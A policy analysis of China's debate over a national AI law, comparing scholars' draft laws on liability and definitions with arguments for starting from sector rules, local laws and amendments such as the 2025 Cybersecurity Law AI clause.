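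The claim against A is more complicated because the draft doesn't explain how three of its articles fit together. Article 90 places liability on the company that builds on a foundation model. A shares that liability if it knew or should have known that B was using the model illegally and did nothing, unless the model is open source. But if A's model counts as critical AI, Article 85 would require A to prove that it was not at fault. Article 86 also makes developers liable for their own failures, such as a missing risk assessment. Article 90 is the most specific, so a court might well follow it and leave B to pay. If B had no money, the user would depend on B's insurance, which the draft encourages but does not require (Articles 26 and 91).

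Both texts would give the user a right to an explanation in serious cases (Article 36 of the Model Law, Article 35 of the March 2024 draft). Both would require companies to keep logs, but neither would give an injured person the right to see them. Zhang Yi's concern about victims who cannot collect evidence would therefore remain, except where a company has to prove it was not at fault.

The Model Law does better on Zhang's complaint that "service provider" is undefined, though it doesn't fully resolve it. Qiheng Chen, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, considered the law major progress over the generative AI measures because it divides responsibility more clearly between model developers and app companies. Under the Model Law, a developer could not cite a contract or trade secrets to refuse to help an app company meet its duties.

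But Article 71 of the Model Law blurs this distinction again. Its definition of "provider" includes anyone who gives technical support to commercial AI services, so it covers both the platform operator and the technical supporter, whom Zhang wanted to separate. The Chinese text defines a "developer" as someone engaged *only* in research and development (仅从事). Company A also sells access to its model, so it would be a provider and could argue that Article 43's special duties for foundation model developers do not apply to it.

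The March 2024 draft defines developers as those who develop AI and providers as those who provide it (Article 94). One company can be both. Most of the duties apply to "developers and providers" together, but the liability rules separate the two more clearly. Cheng Ying wrote that lawmakers tended to put responsibility on the service provider even though it often had little control over the technology. In the recipe case, Article 90 would still leave most of the liability with B, which cannot see inside A's model.

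### Criticism and revisions

Several DigiChina contributors noted that nobody could judge version 1.0's negative list without knowing what was on it. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold the technology back. Zhou Hui later argued that a list would give companies more certainty than risk levels with unclear boundaries. That is a reasonable case for having a list, but Zhou's essay did not describe what would go on it.

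Shi also doubted that a new authority would end the rivalry between regulators, which Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水). The Personal Information Protection Law had put the Cyberspace Administration in charge of coordination, but several agencies still supervised privacy. Shi thought a National AI Office would need explicit powers, along with limits on those of existing agencies. Version 2.0 kept the single authority and, according to Zhou, set out its duties more systematically.

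In the draft by Zhang Linghan's group, existing departments would each supervise AI in their own field (Article 59) under a national coordination mechanism (Article 58). This would be easier to set up than a new agency, but it closely resembles the arrangement that Shi said had failed for privacy.

Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, expected companies to struggle with overlapping registrations and security assessments under the Model Law and existing data law. Cheng Ying reported that companies already had this problem, because they could not easily separate the evaluation of large models from ethics reviews. Cheng wanted a single system, but the March 2024 draft keeps the ethics review and adds a risk assessment that checks whether the review took place.

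The drafters' clearest change was on open source. Chen had criticised version 1.0 for treating open-source developers like everyone else, although many could not afford to comply. Version 2.0 let providers of free, open-source AI reduce or avoid liability under certain conditions. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) also reported plans for open-source communities and guidelines for companies. The drafters do not seem to have said whether the forum prompted any of this.

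*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* continued in the same direction, adding a "safe harbor" from liability for generative AI and more support for small companies, according to a summary by Zhou, Cao and colleagues. It also added protection for whistleblowers and rights for users, so the revisions did not all favour industry.

Yang Jianjun, a co-author of the March 2024 draft, wrote in the essays that the law should prevent AI systems from scoring people's social behaviour or detecting their emotions at work and in education. The draft contains neither ban, and Article 76 allows AI to be used for social credit scoring as long as it does not infringe people's rights, including equal access to public services.

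### Did CPPCC members or officials use these drafts?

No CPPCC member is known to have cited either draft in a proposal for an AI law. Zhang Yi could have read version 1.0 before the March 2024 session, but the other draft came out after that session closed. The closest known connection is that CPPCC member Yu Xiaohui headed the academy where Cheng Ying worked, but there is no evidence that Yu used the draft.

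The evidence on official drafters is only slightly better. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the people who wrote version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation. These advisers could have taken ideas from the Model Law into official discussions, but that does not show that officials adopted any. Wang and colleagues cite the science ministry's reply of 14 August 2024 to a proposal on promoting generative AI. They report that the reply confirmed the AI law's place in the State Council's plan, but mention no reference to the scholars' texts.

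Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft is public, so nobody outside the government can compare one with the scholars' drafts. Even if an official draft resembled a scholars' draft, both could have borrowed from existing Chinese rules or the EU's AI Act.

Wang and colleagues argue that experts have substantially shaped Chinese legislation, and cite the Personal Information Protection Law as their example. All five are also listed as drafters of version 3.0, so they are not neutral observers. Their example is weaker than they suggest. A government office asked a team of scholars to work on that law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. But the official effort then stalled for years, and Graham Webster, who introduced the DigiChina forum, found little of the 2005 text in the law that took effect in 2021.

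## The case for narrower rules first, and where the two sides disagree

Few people in this debate oppose a national AI law outright. Those who would wait want to start with rules that are quicker to write and easier to change. Lü Hongbing, the CPPCC member who preferred to begin with administrative regulations, explained why in a Global Times interview on 5 March 2025, *It’s imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation*.

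Lü said AI was unusually hard to legislate for because nobody could predict the technology, the industry or the risks. Lü said the government should keep researching broader legislation but meanwhile quickly issue State Council regulations for one field, generative AI. Chinese officials call this "small, fast and nimble" legislation (小快灵), meaning short rules on one narrow problem. The term also covers short laws, such as the 32-article law against food waste from 2021.

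Lü's examples came partly from legal practice. Families had asked whether a former employer could make AI videos of a dead relative. Fraudsters had used AI-generated faces and voices to pose as old classmates. Chatbots had held violent or otherwise unsuitable conversations with children. Existing law already covers some of this, since the Civil Code lets close relatives sue over a dead person's portrait, reputation or privacy, and fraud is a crime with or without AI. The need for new rules is therefore clearest for the chatbots.

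The regulations Lü wanted would:

- define the rights and duties of developers, service providers, users, regulators and the public
- apply "socialist core values" to all stages of generative AI
- make developers filter their training data, check that its sources are legal, and remove unsuitable content from existing models by erasing data or retraining
- have people recheck flagged content, and encourage whistleblowers and outside researchers to help improve the filters
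- make developers pay royalties when they use copyrighted works commercially

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI already require respect for core values and legal sources of data, so part of this would repeat existing rules at a higher legal rank, though the royalties would be new. Lü thought it impractical to get permission for every dataset but still wanted developers to negotiate with rights holders, which may mean deals with publishers rather than with each author. The Copyright Law lets an administrative regulation, but not a ministry rule, add to its list of permitted uses, so rank matters here too. But those uses are free of charge, so a compulsory royalty might require changing the Copyright Law itself.

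### Wang Hongyu's order of steps

Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, had made a similar case eight months earlier, in a speech about the AI law at a conference in Beijing on 11 July 2024. Wang was director of the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, whose staff work on most bills that reach the Standing Committee. Geopolitechs (2024), which summarises the speech, notes that the commission has to approve such appearances and treats Wang's words as the commission's official view.

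Wang accepted that AI caused problems with intellectual property, liability, data protection and ethics, but warned against exaggerating them. Wang argued that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展就是最大的不安全) and that too much concern for safety could halt AI development and make China lose its competitive position.

Wang's historical example was Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag and limited these vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had steam engines in mind, but it kept the low speed limits until 1896, about ten years after the first petrol cars. The example shows how long a bad rule can last. But the act was itself a narrow law on one technology, so it is more a warning against detailed restrictions of any legal rank, including narrow rules that can be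 made quickly, than against a general law.

Wang proposed to proceed in this order:

1. Interpret existing laws flexibly, for example to decide when developers may train models on copyrighted works.
2. For particular uses of AI, authorise rules by local governments or the State Council, as China did with connected vehicles.
3. Where the industry urgently needs clear rules, pass "small, fast and nimble" legislation or amend existing laws.

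This plan still included a general AI law, but it would cover only basic issues common to all AI. Wang also suggested changing the criminal law to deal with serious abuse. Geopolitechs predicted that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years, and nearly two and a half years later, it has not enacted one.

### Zhi Zhenfeng's conditions for a law

Zhi Zhenfeng, the CASS scholar who prefers to legislate field by field, explained why more fully in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. Zhi wants a unified AI law eventually, but argues that China already has experience with small, fast rules, which have worked against problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. Industries use AI so differently that a single law for all of them could end up as empty principles. Court cases and local experiments would also give the drafters of a later national law something to build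 on.

Asked when the time would be right, Zhi said lawmakers must first understand how AI develops, how industries actually use it, and how the present rules and regulators are working. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi did not say how much understanding would be enough, so anyone who wanted to delay the law could say each year that lawmakers did not yet know enough.

Legal Daily also interviewed Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University Law School. Dai praised the tools that regulators had developed for social media, games and online shopping and thought they suited AI well. But Dai wanted the legislation itself to be a top-level framework that lists the values and rights everyone in the industry must consider and settles who decides what, and by which procedure. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) prints excerpts from both scholars as one continuous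 text, so English readers could easily think that Dai also argued for sector rules first. Lawmakers could pass much of Dai's framework without meeting Zhi's first condition, because deciding who will make future decisions doesn't require knowing how AI will develop.

Some would begin with local laws. He Jie, a CPPCC member, told Global Times in March 2026 that cities and provinces could legislate first and the country could then draw on their experience, citing Shenzhen's regulation as an example. *AI立法地方探路*, an October 2026 article in the state news magazine 瞭望, also describes local AI laws as exploratory steps toward later safety rules.

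### Keeping pace with the technology

Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, would rather keep adjusting the existing rules than pass an all-encompassing AI law. In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Fudan University, 2026), Yao writes that such a law is "by no means the best path". Yao thinks the wider effects of something new can take about ten years to become visible, and that a law with real force meets little resistance after that, but says AI is moving too fast for this.

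Yao's cautionary example is the EU, whose AI Act took effect in August 2024. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added most of them after ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 the Commission was already proposing to loosen restrictions on training data. Chinese ministries work much faster. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August.

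The scholars who want a law answer that it can leave out the parts that change. In the 2024 essays by Yang and colleagues, Cheng Ying recommends provisions that are "better coarse than detailed" (宜粗不宜细). Zhou Hui would have the law give only a general direction on questions that nobody can settle yet. Zhang Linghan would let regulators move AI systems between risk levels and update the guidelines as the technology develops. Ministry rules could then change as quickly as they do now while the law stays the same.

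This is a good answer to Yao, but it invites Zhi's objection about empty principles. That objection is more serious for some provisions than for others. A threshold for computing power may be out of date within a year or two, but a right for injured users to see a company's logs, or a rule on who must prove fault, would be just as useful whatever model the company runs. The speed of AI development is therefore a strong reason to keep technical detail out of the law, but gives little reason to delay rules on liability and evidence.

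Later events have weakened one argument for a law. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue wrote in the same essays that the risks of generative AI had become fairly stable and fell into known types, so lawmakers could now concentrate on a unified system. Two years later, the Cyberspace Administration and five other departments had to issue separate measures for AI services that imitate human companions.

### Enforcing ministry rules

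Zhou Hui's main argument for a law is that the existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they cover and what regulators can do. A ministry rule can normally set a fine of no more than 100,000 yuan, while the scholars' drafts would allow fines of several percent of a company's revenue. The generative AI measures set no fines of their own and refer to the penalties in other laws. Where those laws have no applicable provision, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend the service.

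Still, ministry rules are stronger in practice than their rank suggests. Suspending a service can cost a company far more than a fine. Many providers must also file with the regulator before launching a generative AI service, and few would want to anger the office that handles the filings. Lü counted nearly 200 registered models in March 2025, and the Fudan interview gives a figure of nearly 800 a year later.

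Regulators can also use the laws China already has. *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin Xin, 2026) describes a Beijing company whose app secretly uploaded data about which other apps users had installed, and demanded unnecessary access to their phones' storage when they used its AI portrait feature. The regulator fined the company under the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. It did not need an AI law, which supports Wang's advice to start with existing law, but the case concerned privacy, which already has its own law.

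Existing rules offer less help to people with other complaints. In the recipe app case, the regulator could suspend the app, but no ministry rule could make the company prove it was not at fault. Lü's State Council regulations could raise the fines, but they couldn't change the basic rules of civil liability either.

Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy and head of the Sichuan lawyers' association, told Global Times that the current rules were fragmented and lacked a higher law to set common principles and divide responsibility. The supporters of a law have the better case on the rules' legal rank, and Zhi, who wants to raise some ministry rules to a higher level, partly concedes this.

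### Competing with foreign companies

Some scholars share Wang's worry about competition. In *人工智能立法*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) argue that the EU can put safety first because it mostly imports its AI, whereas China is trying to catch up with the United States and would hurt its own developers by doing the same. Cheng Ying also fears that uniform regulation would slow China down, and adds that a law that treats all companies equally could favour large ones because small ones know little about the rules.

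But Cheng wants an AI law, and so does Zhang Linghan, who uses nearly the same slogan as Wang. Zhang took the line "not developing is the greatest insecurity" from a *People's Daily* report on Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business leaders in June 2023. Wang used the idea to argue for legislating slowly, while Zhang concludes that the law needs a chapter on promoting AI and lighter duties for companies. Yao opposes an all-encompassing law but thinks regulation can help innovation, because companies invest more confidently when they know what they are allowed to do.

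The two sides disagree less about competition than they seem to. The effect on companies depends on what the law contains. The Model Law's permit for listed products could cause real delays, while Li Jinghong's promotion law would put few new duties on companies.

There is little evidence on how much the present rules burden companies. The number of registered models roughly quadrupled in a year, so the filing requirement has not stopped companies from launching products, but nobody knows how many they would have launched without it. The National Development and Reform Commission does not seem to regard a law as a threat to growth. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports that the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, celebrated 10 billion downloads of Chinese models at the same July briefing where the commission promised faster work on the AI law.

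### One law for many sectors

Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, wrote in the 2024 essays that self-driving cars mainly raise questions about accidents, facial recognition about data, and generative AI about copyright. No legal code has ever covered everything, and Zheng expects an AI law to deliberately leave gaps for sector laws to fill. Cheng Ying would leave road tests and medical AI liability to such laws.

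Xu and Zhang give examples of the problems a broader law could cause. The EU law bans certain systems that influence people subconsciously, and they argue that a strict reading of this ban could cover ordinary recommendations on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A law might also label self-driving cars high-risk and keep the label after they had become safe. They point out that without a single law, the EU's 27 member states might each have written their own, a reason that does not apply to China.

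Their solution is a national law with common rules, plus separate rules for each field, which they would largely leave to local legislatures. This could bring back the fragmentation that Li Shiliang complained about. For example, a self-driving car that meets Shenzhen's rules may not be allowed to drive outside the city.

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法*, would put the differences into the law itself. Sun, a professor at Zhejiang University, thinks that people wrongly imagine all the risks of AI arriving together, and that this anxiety leads to excessive regulation. Sun's AI law would have four groups of fields:

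- In courts and schools, human judgement would come before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and the military, a system would have to meet strict standards for both what it can do and how well it understands the task.
- In finance and public administration, fairness and audits would come first.
- In media and industry, efficiency could come first, within limits set by copyright, truthfulness and labour protection.

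One large model, however, can serve all four groups. A hospital, a bank and a newspaper may all build on the same model, but the health, finance and press regulators would each see only the product in their own field. If the fault is in the model, no regulator is clearly responsible for it. This is the best reason to have a general law as well as sector rules, and it gets stronger as more products depend on a few developers.

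Most of these authors, like Zhang Yi in 2024, propose both a national law and sector rules, but they disagree about which should come first. Starting with sector rules gives quicker results, but each ministry may define "provider" differently, and a later law would have to reconcile the definitions. This has already happened on a small scale with the rules on deep synthesis and generative AI, which divide responsibility differently.

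### The Cybersecurity Law amendment

The amendment of the Cybersecurity Law shows what the third of Wang's steps can achieve. The NPC Standing Committee adopted it on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The first draft, submitted in September 2025, did not mention AI. According to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), the drafters added an AI article to the second draft after suggestions from lawmakers and the public. The article became law within about two months, although the Cyberspace Administration had first proposed amending the law in 2022.

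Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms and the building of training data resources and computing power. The state is also to improve ethical standards, strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, and promote the use of AI. The article's second paragraph supports using AI for cybersecurity.

All of these tasks fall to the state. The article gives companies no new duties, sets no penalties and does nothing for the victims Zhang Yi described. The amendment did raise fines elsewhere, including the maximum for operators of critical infrastructure, which rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). But those fines punish security failures, such as the breakdown of an important network, not harm done by an AI product. In *評析近期中國將人工智慧納入《網路安全法》對民主、法治與人權的衝擊* (2026), Hung Chin-fu, a political scientist in Taiwan, criticises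 the article for giving individuals no right to privacy, information or redress, and sees it mainly as an extension of state control.

Caixin Global read the amendment as part of a shift away from a single AI law, which had stalled. It quoted Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer in Zhejiang, who thought adding AI clauses to existing laws was more practical while a comprehensive law was not ready. That reading was reasonable in October 2025, five months after the State Council had dropped the named bill from its plan. It is harder to defend now, because the State Council promised "comprehensive legislation" in May 2026 and Caixin reported in November that work on it would speed up.

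Article 20 also has too little detail to replace an AI law, but it could help prepare for one. Ministries need a basis in a law or a State Council rule to impose new duties on companies, and Article 20 gives them a general basis for supervising AI safety. Zhi and Zhang Yanlai both value it as a legal foundation. An AI law could later turn the article's commitments on ethics and risk monitoring into specific duties.

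The planned chapter on autonomous vehicles in the Road Traffic Safety Law would apply the same method more ambitiously. If it settles who pays after a crash, the drafters of an AI law could leave out one of their most difficult subjects.
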